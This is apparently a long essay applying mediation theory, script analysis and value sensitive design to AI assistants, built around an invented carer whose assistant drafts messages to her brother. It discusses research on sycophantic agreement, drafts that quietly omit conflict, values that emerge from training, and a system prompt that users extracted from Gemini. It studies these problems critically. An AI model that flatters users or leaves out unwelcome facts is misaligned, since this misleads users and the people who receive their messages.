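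A draft like this invites Mara to send it at once, and to write more often, because each message takes so little effort. It inhibits her from phoning her brother, who would have heard how she sounded. It also replaces the clumsy, upset message that would have made him ring her. Mara ends up supplying updates that her brother reads but has no need to act on.

Varying how Mara uses the assistant helps to locate the cause of the omission. She could ask it for a list of things to raise on the phone, or ask what her brother would want to know that the draft leaves out. She could also write the message herself and have the assistant check only the medical facts. In each case, the quarrel may well come up. The omission therefore comes from asking for a finished draft, from Mara's wish to avoid an argument, and from training that rewards the drafts people like to send, rather than from the assistant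 alone.

A satisfaction rating would not capture the effect of this over a year. Mara's brother receives forty calm messages and never offers to fly over, because nothing in them suggests that anyone needs him. Mara approved every message, and each omission was defensible, since nobody has to report every quarrel. The harm comes from the messages taken together, and it falls partly on her brother and father, who give no ratings, and partly on Mara, who cannot trace her exhaustion to any particular draft.

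The messages also affect Mara's own memory. When a doctor asks how her father has been since the spring, she scrolls through what she sent and reads about a calmer year than the one she had. Since everything in the messages is true, this is one way she could come to take "candid" to mean "accurate".

The analysis does not prove that the assistant caused any of this, and her brother may be glad of an excuse to stay at home. But the developer can now check how Mara's rough notes differ from what she sent, and how her brother's impression of the year differs from hers.

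### Mediation theory and a fixed set of values

In *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values*, Han, Kelly and colleagues (2022) apply mediation theory to alignment and combine it with the theory of material values, which goes back to the German philosopher Max Scheler. Scheler held that people grasp values through feeling, and that values have content and rank independent of anyone's preferences. "Material" here means "having content", in contrast to Kant's purely formal moral law. Han and colleagues conclude that it is possible to define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the stable life tasks that AI systems will take on. They also think that technological mediation can foster alignment between designers and users.

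The two theories fit together awkwardly. Looking after an ageing parent is as stable a life task as any, yet Mara's idea of what it involves changed within a year, as mediation theory would lead us to expect. A follower of Scheler could answer that the value of candour has not changed and that Mara merely sees it less clearly than she did. This would give the developer a standard that the assistant cannot shift. But someone would still have to judge who sees the value clearly, and the people available to judge probably use assistants too.

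### Asking users what the system is like to live with

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) offers methods for studying how people experience AI systems over time. The researchers developed these methods in three studies in the summer of 2025. Two were about Day, a chatbot they built to talk like a friend, and the third was about software engineers.

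One method is an interview that reveals the system in stages. After about a month of conversations with Day, each participant reread them and marked the moments that stood out. Next, they read anonymous excerpts from other people's conversations. Finally, the researchers showed them the profile, memories and conversational goals that Day had been using. Of the 22 participants, 11 said that Day had an agenda of its own. Seeing the goals changed how everyone understood Day, but they kept using phrases such as "Day wanted depth". The alterity relation evidently persisted after the explanation, so a developer should not expect a notice about how the system works to change how people relate to it.

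The other study of Day, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), concerned values. The researchers recruited 20 people, whose average age was 23, through personal and professional networks. Participants chatted with Day, which ran on the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, for between 7 and 52 days. Each then spent two hours examining how a language model had interpreted the conversations.

In the interview, participants first explored a graph of the topics they had talked about, with the evidence for each. Four AI imitations of them then answered moral and personal questions, and participants rated the answers without knowing how the researchers had made each imitation. One imitation drew on their chats, another drew on their answers to a standard 57-item values questionnaire, a third had their values inverted, and a fourth was random. Finally, participants compared a chart of their own questionnaire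 answers with a chart of the model's predictions from their chats, and they could read the model's explanation for every score.

On the personal questions, the imitations based on chats reached 77% alignment with the participants, compared with 25% for the inverted imitations. The predicted questionnaire scores correlated moderately with participants' own answers (about 0.58), although the model overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

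The most important result for alignment is that five of the 20 participants preferred the model's chart to their own. Yun and colleagues report that one of them realised she had misread some of the survey questions. Another, who is Korean, attributed her cautious answers to a habit of picking "something in the middle". In these cases the model may have corrected a poor measurement. But some participants found the model's reasons so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot, and several noticed themselves doing it. A developer who shows people a portrait of their values and asks them to confirm it therefore couldn't tell from their answers whether the model had corrected a mistake or persuaded them. Showing some people a deliberately wrong portrait would help to separate the two.

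In Verbeek's terms, a graph of chat topics amplifies what people choose to type to a chatbot and reduces everything else in their lives, so the portrait could be wrong. One participant compared it to the moon, which shows only one side. Mara's assistant has the same limitation, since most of what she has told it about her father comes from days when she had something to complain about.

### What a breakdown reveals

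In the companionship study, one woman had built a warm relationship with Day in Italian. When it forgot everything and switched gender, she felt she had lost her "bestie". Yun and colleagues compare this to the moment when Heidegger's hammer breaks and its user notices it as an object.

Possati (2024), in *Mediation and Anti-Mediation*, argues that postphenomenologists have undervalued breakdowns because they regard a broken artefact as junk that no longer mediates anything. He separates technical errors, which are faults inside the machine, from anomalies, in which the relation with the user goes wrong even if the machine works as built. His main case is an exchange between the mental-health chatbot Woebot and a woman he calls Emma, re-enacted from her testimony. She told it she felt hopeless, and it kept recommending breathing exercises. Possati thinks this failure can also count as a turning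 point, because it ended her belief that the machine could save her. He compares breakdowns to a vaccine that, in small doses, protects people from "anti-mediation", his term for mediation so heavy that it cuts people off from the world it should connect them to.

The comparison claims too much. By Possati's own account, Emma came away lonelier and more sceptical, and a person in a crisis should not have to discover a chatbot's limits this way. Still, a breakdown can expose a dependence that smooth use hides. If Mara's assistant is out of service for a weekend, she may find that she no longer knows how to tell her brother about a quarrel. A developer could ask users about outages that happen anyway and learn things that ratings of a working product don't capture.

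### What an alignment team could change

Verbeek describes Eternally Yours, a Dutch designers' collective that started from the observation that people throw away many products long before they wear out. One of its designs is a couch whose velour has a pattern that appears only with use, so that wear makes the couch more interesting to its owner. The designers designed the fabric this way because they had considered how the couch would affect people's attachment to it.

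In the study of software engineers, ten junior engineers debugged a program with an AI coding tool, and five senior engineers then reviewed the code and the juniors' prompts. Yun and colleagues similarly suggest making such reviews a regular practice, so that a reviewer can see how much of the reasoning came from the engineer. They leave open whether the reviews would keep juniors learning or become paperwork.

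Mara's developer could have the assistant point out what it has left out of her notes before she sends the draft. The developer could also ask some recipients what they would have wanted to know, and stop counting "sent without changes" as a success in family messages. Ratings might well fall, because many people leave out a quarrel on purpose and would find the reminder irritating. The team can use mediation analysis to identify what it would be giving up, but critics complain that the method contains no moral or political standard for deciding whether to make the trade-off.

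The team also should not make the decision alone. Verbeek recommends constructive technology assessment, in which designers meet users, pressure groups and others with a stake in the product while it is still in development. He adds that the agenda must explicitly include the technology's likely effects on perception and action, because otherwise the participants will discuss only one another's interests. At a meeting about Mara's assistant, her brother could explain what he had concluded from forty calm messages.

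### Whether analysts would agree, and whether findings scale

Two analysts of Mara's case would probably agree on how many quarrels appear in her notes and in her sent messages, since both could count them. They would be more likely to disagree about who she has become. One might see a daughter withdrawing from her father, and the other a carer who has found a way to keep going. The growing list of relations makes agreement harder, because each new relation gives analysts another way to classify the same scene.

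The interview studies have this problem too. Yun and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work and doesn't require different coders to reach the same result. A company could test agreement cheaply by giving two analysts the same conversations and comparing their lists before they confer. Items found by only one analyst may still be real, but the team should check them before changing a product used by millions.

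A single case also doesn't show how common an effect is, or whether it has the same direction for everyone. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who had romantic relationships with AI companions. Some found relief in these relationships and others were harmed. Pang and colleagues propose that the companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. (Ihde uses "amplification" differently, for the way a technology brings out aspects of the world.) If something similar holds for assistants, a change that helps Mara could hurt someone else, such as a man who starts a fight with his sister in every email and may need the calm drafts.

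Yun and colleagues concede that their methods do not scale as surveys and log analysis do, and they recommend combining the two. In Mara's case, close study of one user produces the hypothesis that drafts remove conflict from family messages. The developer can then look for this effect in messages from several thousand consenting users, without anyone having to agree on who those users have become. It can measure how often a draft omits a conflict mentioned in the notes, and whether users' own notes mention fewer conflicts over the months.

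### Ritter's objections to the method

Such a count covers only the effects the analyst thought to look for. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, considers this a basic weakness of postphenomenology. Its practitioners study particular technologies but have no principled way of choosing them. Novelty is a poor guide, since the newest device may not change experience the most. Nor can anyone know how much a technology changes experience before studying it.

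Ritter raises several further problems. Postphenomenologists mostly study technologies in use, although people who never fly still live in a world they know they could cross by plane. They tend to pair one individual with one device and overlook the larger systems to which both belong. They want to generalize from their cases, but multistability makes it hard to say what stays the same from one case to the next. Without a defined procedure, the investigator's bias can determine the conclusions. Ritter also observes that no arrow in the school's diagrams runs from the technology to the human being. That omission matters more for an assistant that asks questions and makes suggestions than for a pair of glasses.

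Some of this is less serious for an alignment team, which already knows what technology it has to study. But the team still has to choose which uses of the product to examine, and that choice can bias its findings. An analyst who suspects trouble with candour will look at Mara's messages, while one who began with her father's medical letters would have written about privacy. The team can reduce this bias by examining some randomly chosen moments of use as well as the ones that look important. It can also interview people who do not use the assistant, such as Mara's brother, who might say that he has begun to wonder who writes her messages and now doubts even the ones she wrote herself.

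Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, respond to the charge of individualism. They study people who ask ChatGPT to describe them, then dispute the description, edit it and show it to others. Through these exchanges, people develop shared standards for how a person should appear, so a conversation with a chatbot that seems private is already part of public life. The same could happen in Mara's family if her brother replies that he is glad things are calmer and she learns from this what a good update looks like. Longo and Kudina show that an analyst can trace how one person's use of a system affects a group, but this takes extra work that a study of a single user can easily leave out.

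The best general reply to Ritter is to treat the cases only as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. It then matters less that the analyst chose them unsystematically or that another analyst would have described them differently. This reply would probably not satisfy Ritter, because he asks for a theory of how technology shapes the whole framework of experience, not for stricter empirical procedures. He gives the telescope as an example of a device that changed how people experience the world, including those who have never looked through one.

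This part of his criticism still applies to the combined method. Suppose within a few years nearly everyone comes to expect family messages to be calm and well organised, whether or not they use an assistant. A developer who compared heavy users with light users would find no difference, because both groups would have changed.

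## Finding the behaviour that a model prescribes to its users

Even when a change has reached everyone, the company may still have a record of some of the causes in the instructions it gave raters, the prompts its staff wrote and the buttons they put on the screen. Akrich and Latour devised script analysis to study design choices like these. The analyst works out what kind of user the designers had in mind and what they expected that user to do, then watches what real users do.

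### A lamp for people who would leave it alone

Akrich uses "inscription" to mean building assumptions about users, and prescriptions for them, into an artefact. Her best example, in Bijker and Law's edited collection, is the solar lighting kit whose plugs she overlooked in Paris. Akrich (1987) had explained in *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* that the kit began with the AFME, a French government agency promoting new energy sources. The agency wanted to help French solar cell manufacturers find a market and to provide lighting in developing countries, which well-meaning informants had described as an urgent need.

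The kit consisted of a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. Its designers had a sensible reason for every detail.

| Choice | The designers' reason | What it meant for the household |
|---|---|---|
| Direct current | Converting it to alternating current would waste scarce power. | Local electricians knew only alternating current and might ruin the kit by connecting it the wrong way round. |
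| Wires of fixed length | Longer wires lose power. | The kit did not fit rooms of different sizes. |
| Non-standard plugs | People could not tamper with the connections. | Nobody could adapt the wiring. |
| Watertight batteries | They need no maintenance. | Shops outside the capital did not sell replacements. |
| No separate switch | A switch would give people a way into the circuit. | The only switch was on the lamp itself, usually out of reach. |

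The contractor who installed the kits told people not to call a local electrician and promised to come twice a year to repair any faults. People who were used to ordinary batteries wanted to know when to add water.

The designers' clients were the agency and the governments that would receive the kits as gifts, so the kit had to work whatever the household did to it. The designers therefore imagined a user who would do nothing to it. Akrich notes that nobody had set out to exclude the electricians and shopkeepers who might have helped the kit spread.

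Akrich calls recovering a script "de-scription". The analyst goes back and forth between the imagined user and the real ones. In a glossary in the same collection, Akrich and Latour add that this requires a crisis, because nobody notices a script that everyone follows. The crisis may come from a newcomer unfamiliar with the object, a breakdown, the object's history or an experiment that deliberately disrupts its use.

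In French Polynesia, the crisis came from a regulator that cut off the current when the charge ran low, to protect the battery. The designers could have given people a meter and let them plan their own use, but did not trust them to put the battery before their immediate wishes. People who lost power while watching television telephoned the electrician. Tired of evening repairs, the electricians wired a fuse in parallel with the regulator, so that a household could bypass it and wait until morning for help. Anyone who had read only the specifications would have concluded that these households lived within the limits of their batteries.

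### How a hotel gets its keys back

Some scripts are easier to ignore than others. In *Technology is Society Made Durable*, Latour (1991) explains how designers strengthen scripts, using the example of a hotel manager whose guests go out with their room keys and lose them. Latour calls the behaviour the manager wants from guests a program of action, and the behaviour that goes against it an anti-program.

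The manager first asks guests to leave their keys at the desk, and a few comply. He puts up a sign, and a few more do. Then he attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and nearly everyone hands it in, because nobody wants to carry it around the city. If a guest breaks the ring to free the key, the manager can have the ring soldered. He could also post a guard at every door to search people, which would probably solve the problem but drive away his guests.

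The earlier measures remain necessary. Latour also imagines a manager who keeps the weights but stops asking guests to return their keys and stops putting up signs. The guests then carry the weighted keys around town, and no one knows what the manager wants anymore.

Monteiro and Hanseth (1996), in *Social shaping of information infrastructure*, point out that Latour constructed the example for teaching, so it is not evidence of how guests behave. They conclude from the example that nobody can know beforehand how strong an inscription has to be, so a designer has to try one and see.

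The guests who hand in their keys do what the manager wanted, but they do it to be rid of a lump of metal. People can follow a script without changing their values, so an analyst who finds that they comply still has to ask whether they care about anything new. Compliance can become habit, however. In his later chapter, Latour uses "incorporation" for the process by which written instructions turn into skills that people no longer think about. For example, drivers start an unfamiliar car without opening the manual.

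Much of that chapter is about delegation, the handing of a task or a judgement from people to an artefact. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers so that a police officer doesn't have to. Latour suggests working out what people have delegated to an artefact by imagining it gone and listing what they would have to do instead. Without an automatic door closer, someone would have to shut the door after every visitor.

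Latour uses "prescription" to mean the behaviour that a device imposes in return on the people who use it. A door closer with a strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to be quick. A hydraulic closer shuts the door gently but takes its energy from the person who pushes it open, and Latour's small nephews and grandmother were not strong enough to do so.

### Collecting the prescriptions in an assistant

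An analyst can do the same work on a language model. The analyst first identifies where prescriptions enter and what kind of user each one assumes, then observes real use and records where people follow the script, adapt it or refuse it.

Monteiro and Hanseth suggest four questions to ask of any inscription: who made it, what use they anticipated, what material they used, and how much effort it takes to oppose it. They also complain that by discussing "the technology" as a whole, researchers let the designers of particular parts avoid responsibility. The same complaint applies to talk about "the model", because one team may have written the rating instructions and another the system prompt, and the script may come from either.

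For Mara's assistant, with invented details, the collection might look like this.

| Place | What the analyst finds | The user it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A great many polished emails | Someone who wants her message to read like other people's |
| Rating instructions | "Choose the reply you would rather receive" | Someone who can judge a reply as soon as she has read it |
| Written principles | "Respect the user's wishes" | Someone whose wishes settle the matter |
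| System prompt | "Be warm. Offer a finished draft" | A busy person who wants the task done |
| Stored profile | "Carer, often tired, dislikes conflict" | The person Mara was when the note was made |
| Interface | A send button directly under the draft | Someone who has finished thinking |

Each of these assumptions is reasonable for some users. Together they describe a tired person who knows what she wants to say and needs help only with the wording. Mara fits that description on some days, but after the visit when her father accused her of theft, she did not know what she wanted to tell her brother.

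### The rater as an imagined user

Rating instructions assign a role to the rater, who stands in for all future users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three public collections of ratings that assign this role differently. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, real users of an open website vote for one of two answers. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

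Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Where the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, raters favoured the less agreeable answer in these cases, by 2.3 points.

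A likely explanation is that visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they like, while people recruited for a study of values consider what a good answer would be. But the collections also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rater's role. In all three collections, the preferred and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore reject the simple explanation that assistants flatter people because raters generally like flattery.

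Some developers delegate the rating to another language model, which scores answers by written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that they expected to make such a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed these values. With the emphasised criteria, the model endorsed claims it should have corrected or qualified 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant word in the criteria can prescribe agreement, but it does not show how often this happens, because the values were selected for their expected effect.

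A stored profile is the most literal case of an imagined user, because the assistant receives a written description of the person before it answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, the largest effect of personalisation they measured. They used synthetic people and one fixed message at a time, so they could not observe how a real person responds to such agreement. If the note about Mara records that she dislikes conflict, the assistant may object less often, which would give her fewer occasions to show that the note is out of date.

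### Reading Gemini's instructions as a script

Companies write some of their prescriptions down in plain language. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026) discusses Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out principles for the model, and a system prompt for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which users extracted from the model and circulated on GitHub in March 2026. The extracted text may be incomplete, and Google can change the prompt at any time, but the text is specific enough to analyse.

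One line instructs Gemini to "mirror the user's tone, formality, energy, and humor". This assumes that the user wants to be answered in the same manner as she is writing. That suits a person joking about a recipe. But if Mara asked for advice in the same mood as when she wrote her four angry lines, Gemini would have to sound angry to follow the instruction.

Another line, "Balance empathy with candor", is written for a user who wants sympathy and may also need to hear something unwelcome. Google's staff could not know when a user would need this, so they delegated the judgement to the model. The line does not mention anyone outside the conversation, so a fully candid answer to Mara could still help her be less than candid with her brother.

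The prompt also forbids Gemini from pretending to have personal experiences or feelings. Latour advises analysts to treat each part of a mechanism as the answer to a possible objection, and prohibitions are particularly informative when read this way. This one suggests that the company had seen the model claim feelings, or expected it to, and imagined a user who might believe it. An analyst with earlier versions of the prompt could find out which lines the company added after particular complaints.

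The literary critics Hua and Raley call the prompt a style manual in the imperative mood. They argue that people could dispute the norms of good language when academies, schools and editors set them, whereas a system trained to maximise scores "admits no appeal". Akrich's electricians give reason to doubt this. Users rephrase, retry and tell the assistant to drop the cheerful tone, and the prompt became public only because some of them refused to leave it hidden. But a user who gets the assistant to change its tone usually does so for only one conversation, and the next user meets the same default unless the company learns of the refusal and acts on it.

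### Traits that nobody chose

A trained model can behave in ways that nobody decided on. By contrast, an engineer puts a speed bump in a road to slow the traffic. The designers of the lighting kit did not intend to shut out local electricians, but they did choose the plugs that had this effect, and Akrich could find out why they chose them.

The clearest evidence comes from *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), in which Arora, Schluter and colleagues trained 15 values into language models one at a time. They began with four existing collections of paired answers, in which a person or a model had marked the better answer in each pair. A language model listed the values that each answer expressed. For a value such as privacy, they kept only the pairs in which just one answer expressed it, and marked that answer as better even where the original judge had preferred the other.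 They then trained eight openly available models from three families on the pairs for each value.

The training also brought out values other than the intended one, some related to it and some contrasting with it. Training on positive values made the models safer. But training on any of the 15 values, which included legality and privacy as well as empathy, made the models more validating and sycophantic and their language more human-like.

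A possible reason is that Arora and colleagues selected whole answers for one quality. An answer that protects privacy better may also differ from the alternative in warmth, length or tone, and the model learns from all these differences. A developer who asked for more privacy might therefore get an assistant that also tells Mara how well she is coping, and no one could tell why from the developer's instructions.

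The labels were imperfect. When people checked a sample of the answers selected for empathy, they recognised empathy in only 38% of them, compared with 77% for privacy. Arora and colleagues attribute this to people expecting empathy from every assistant and so noticing it only when it is exceptional. If so, the checkers illustrate Akrich and Latour's point that a script becomes hard to see when everyone is used to it.

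Behaviour that nobody designed is arguably not a script. Akrich could ask designers what user they had imagined, but when a model flatters people because of an accident in its training data, there may be no imagined user to discover. The analyst can describe the kind of person the behaviour would suit, but this is an interpretation and needs testing against what the model does with many different people. The term "script" is still useful for describing the effect on users, who have to deal with constant validation whether or not anyone planned it. It is less useful for assigning responsibility. Akrich and Latour anticipated part of this difficulty by arguing that people settle who designed something afterwards, through a process they call ascription. A developer could use that idea as an excuse, but it chose the training method and decided to release the result, and it has now been warned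 by the work of Arora and colleagues.

### De-scription with 308,210 conversations

A developer cannot read the whole script in its own documents, so it has to look at conversations. For *Values in the Wild*, a study at Anthropic, Huang, Durmus and colleagues took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values each reply expressed and those the user had stated. It also classified how the reply treated the user's values, from strong support through reframing to strong resistance.

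The resulting catalogue contained 3,307 values from Claude's replies and 2,483 from users' messages. Human reviewers found that the extracted values matched the conversations in 98.8% of the cases they checked. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, as expected from a model trained to be helpful. Many other values appeared only in particular settings. For instance, "healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common when people asked for relationship advice.

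That last finding matters more to a script analyst than the totals. Suppose Mara asks how to get through another Sunday with her father and gets a reply about healthy boundaries, which treats her time as something to protect from him. This may be what she needs to hear, or it may lead her to start seeing her visits as a problem to manage. Either way it is a prescription, and an analyst would struggle to find it by reading a general instruction to be helpful.

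Huang and colleagues also found that Claude mostly supported the values users expressed, often by repeating them, and strongly resisted them in only 3.0% of conversations. It reframed them more often in conversations about personal matters. Some values in the catalogue were rare, undesirable and out of character for Claude, and these led the team to possible jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, a user refuses the script by getting around the model's training.

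As de-scription, the study covers Claude better than its users. Huang and colleagues inferred Claude's values from its choices as well as its words, but to protect privacy they recorded users' values only when users stated them, and 54.9% of the conversations contained no stated user values. They classified how Claude responded to users' values but not what users did with Claude's replies. Later researchers who reused the work also studied models. Arora and colleagues adopted its method of extracting values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues drew their candidate values from its catalogue.

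Anthropic or another developer could use the same tools to add the missing half, which is how users respond. A model could classify whether the user accepted the reply, asked for changes, argued or dropped the subject. Much of what matters would still happen outside the conversation. For example, the company's records would not distinguish a user who copies a draft into her email and rewrites every line from one who sends it unchanged.

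Akrich describes a similar limitation in the electricity meters of Ivory Coast. In one district of Abidjan, the ratio of electricity billed to electricity supplied fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a year, which the company could read as a sign of illegal connections, corrupt staff or trafficking in meters. The company could tell from the ratio that people were departing from the script, but not which people or why, and a developer learns about as much from a fall in thumbs-ups.

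### Where Mara follows, bends and refuses

An analyst with Mara's permission to read her drafts and sent messages would find that Mara mostly complies in the first months. She asks for an update, reads it and sends it. Latour's test of imagining the assistant gone shows how much she has delegated. Without it, she would have to find the words and decide how much her brother ought to know. With it, she receives a finished draft that already reflects a decision about what to tell him, before she has considered the question.

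She also departs from the script. One evening she asks for a draft she doesn't intend to send, because she wants to see what a reasonable person would say. Another time she types a page about her father's cruelty, reads the sympathetic reply and closes the window. The system prompt was written for someone with a task to finish, but she is using the assistant as a diary. The developer's records contain two drafts that she never sent, which a product team might count as failures.

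Her refusals are less frequent and more informative. When the assistant suggests replacing the Wednesday visit with a paid carer, she ignores the suggestion and goes. In October she ignores it again, and in November she books the carer. The analyst should record the dates, because Mara may have stopped refusing as the prescription became her own view. She may also have stopped because her father had got worse and she could no longer manage.

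To find the source of a prescription, the developer can create the kind of disruption that Akrich and Latour recommend. It could remove the instruction to offer a finished draft and give the assistant invented notes like Mara's. If the assistant then asks what her brother ought to know, the omission of quarrels came largely from the prompt, and the developer can correct it quickly. If the replies still leave the quarrels out, the developer can remove the stored profile, then compare versions of the model trained on different ratings. Changing a prompt takes less work than retraining a model, so a developer would do well to test the prompt first.

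### What script analysis adds to a behavioural evaluation

Evaluators already test assistants for many of these faults, so a developer might ask why it needs sociologists. In a good example of current practice, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing, varied how open the user seemed to disagreement and how much was at stake, and had another model grade the single reply to each. Their grader, which is more precise than anything in script analysis, distinguishes justified from inappropriate agreement and matched the experts' verdict on 92.9% of 99 held-out examples.

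Yet Mara's assistant could pass this test and still produce forty calm messages. She asked for updates without making any false claim for it to correct, and each draft was true. The grader checks the model's replies to a user whose role is fixed in advance, but the harm came from the role Mara took on over the year, as someone who sends updates and does not ask for help.

An evaluator could address this with a longer test using a simulated user, which would be better than relying on an analyst's impressions. But the evaluator would have to decide how the simulated user behaves, and would probably assume, as the designers did, that she has a clear request and a way to say whether she is satisfied. Studying real users first would suggest other users to simulate, such as the woman who wants a diary or the one who does not yet know what to say.

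It would also give the evaluator new things to measure, such as how often the assistant asks a question before it drafts, whether it ever suggests a phone call, and whether users write more or less of their own messages after six months. None of these measures has an obviously correct value. A man writing to his landlord does not need a question about his feelings, and a developer that made its assistant query every request would have inscribed a different user, one willing to answer a question every time.

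## Collecting stakeholders' values and designing for values that may change

Mara's father has never used the assistant, but Mara has pasted his medical letters into it, and its drafts affect what his other children know about him. He is not the user the designers have in mind, and user ratings do not include his views. Value sensitive design (VSD) requires a team to look for people like him, find out what they care about and use the answers to design the product.

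### Three kinds of investigation

A VSD team moves back and forth between three kinds of work. In conceptual investigations, it works out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, it studies the people concerned, using interviews, surveys or any other social science method. In technical investigations, it examines how existing features of the technology affect values, or designs new features to support them. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) describe 14 methods for this work and expect designers to combine and adapt them.

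One of the first tasks is to list the direct and indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues ask designers to justify including each group, and they think the reasons for leaving a group out can matter as much. Designers should also declare their own values and the values the project openly supports. For Mara's assistant, the indirect stakeholders would include her father, her siblings, the carers and the doctor's receptionist, and the company would have to write down that it wants subscribers to stay.

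Another method is the value scenario, a short story about life with the technology once it is widely used. A scenario for the assistant might be set five years after release, in a town where most family carers use it. The doctor's receptionist receives a calm, well-organised letter from every family and can no longer tell which families are desperate. A man discovers that his neighbours know he has dementia, because his daughter asked the assistant to write a message to the street's chat group and the message explained why he had been wandering. A team that only listed the product's features would be unlikely to think of either event.

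Scenarios often expose value tensions, where supporting one value harms another. Friedman and colleagues compare values to the threads of a spider's web, because touching one affects the others. A tension can arise between groups, between two people or within one person, and it can shift over time.

### Turning a father's privacy into a test

Engineers must translate a value such as "respect privacy" into design requirements before they can build it into a product. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, divides this translation into two steps. Designers first conceptualise the value, which means saying what it is, largely without reference to the product. They then specify it for the product, first as norms and then as design requirements. He calls the result a values hierarchy. A team can also build one from the bottom up by taking an existing requirement and asking what it is for.

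Privacy has at least three conceptions in the literature, and they lead to different products. If privacy is secrecy, an assistant should collect as little about the father as possible and delete it soon. If privacy is control, he should be able to decide who receives what, and to change his mind. The third conception, Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", holds that information should flow in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. For example, most people think it proper for their doctor, but not their employer, to have their medical details.

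Suppose the developer's researchers interview forty people who depend on a relative's care, including Mara's father. They show each person cards that pair a piece of information with a recipient. Mara's father is happy for her to use a machine to make sense of a hospital letter, and he doesn't mind the care agency knowing about his falls and his pills. He does not want his son to hear that he is incontinent, and it alarms him that a computer might keep any of this information. His answers fit contextual integrity best, since he mainly minds where the information goes. Treating privacy only as control over information would also serve him badly, because he may consent on Monday and have forgotten by Friday.

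| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | The father's privacy |
| Conception | Information about him should go only where it fits the setting in which he shared it. |
| Norm | The assistant may use a relative's health details for the care task at hand. It may not pass them on or keep them for other tasks unless the relative has agreed. |
| First requirement | A draft contains only the health details about another person that its recipient needs for the user's stated purpose. |
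| Second requirement | Health details about another person do not enter the user's stored profile. |

To test the first requirement, engineers could invent 600 conversations, each containing a medical letter and a request for a message. A third of the messages would go to a care agency, a third to a relative and a third to an employer or neighbour. Professional carers and people who receive care would mark in advance which details each recipient needs. The assistant would pass if at most 1% of its drafts disclosed an unnecessary detail and at least 98% of its drafts to care agencies contained everything the carers need for safety. Without the second threshold, an assistant could pass by never mentioning health, and a carer might arrive not knowing that her client is prone to falls.

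The second requirement is simpler to test. The engineers end the conversation, open a new one and ask about the father in twenty different ways. The assistant fails if it produces anything from the letter.

These thresholds are value judgements. If the assistant writes a million such drafts a month, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 disclosures. Although "progress, not perfection" is a motto of VSD, the people whose details leak should have some say in what failure rate is acceptable.

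### Can anyone put a value into a system?

Mara can still type the word "incontinent" herself in a message to her brother. Critics of VSD, among them Anders Albrechtslund, object that use rather than design determines which values a technology realises. Van de Poel accepts that designers do not fully control use, but replies that they determine which actions are available to users, and so make some values easier to realise than others. In his account, designers have embedded a value if people realise it when they use the product properly, according to its use plan.

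This reply works better for a product with a definite purpose. A general assistant has hardly any use plan, since the company sells it for almost everything. The privacy requirement covers messages about care only because someone thought of them, and Mara could disclose the same facts while asking for help with a birthday speech. Training a model towards one value may also change its behaviour in other ways. Arora and colleagues found that training models towards privacy also made them more sycophantic. Where possible, it would be safer to enforce the privacy requirement with ordinary software, such as a filter that keeps medical letters out of the stored profile.

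Van de Poel also concedes that designers don't yet have good methods for validating whether a design embeds the values they intended. He prefers the phrase "design for privacy" to "privacy-by-design" because design alone will never resolve every privacy problem. Passing the test with 600 conversations shows that the drafts meet the requirement, but not that the father has his privacy. The researchers could partly check this by showing a sample of drafts to the people they interviewed and asking whether they would object to any.

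### When his privacy conflicts with candour

Mara's brother would be better informed if the assistant reminded her of what its drafts leave out. But one thing they left out was her father's accusation that she had stolen his bank card. The accusation may be a symptom of his illness, and he might be mortified if his son knew of it. A feature that makes Mara more candid could therefore reduce her father's privacy.

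Van de Poel describes four ways of dealing with conflicting values. The team could optimise by putting both values on one scale and finding the best total, but this would require assigning a number to the father's embarrassment. It could satisfice by setting a minimum for each value, such as requiring that the brother learn of anything that puts his father in danger. It could respecify one of the values. Or it could innovate by looking for a design that avoids the conflict, such as suggesting that Mara and her father phone the brother together.

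Respecification seems the most promising option here. Being candid with her brother may require Mara to tell him how she is coping, but not to report everything her father did. Her brother most needed to hear "It was a bad visit, and I don't think I can go on like this", which discloses none of her father's symptoms.

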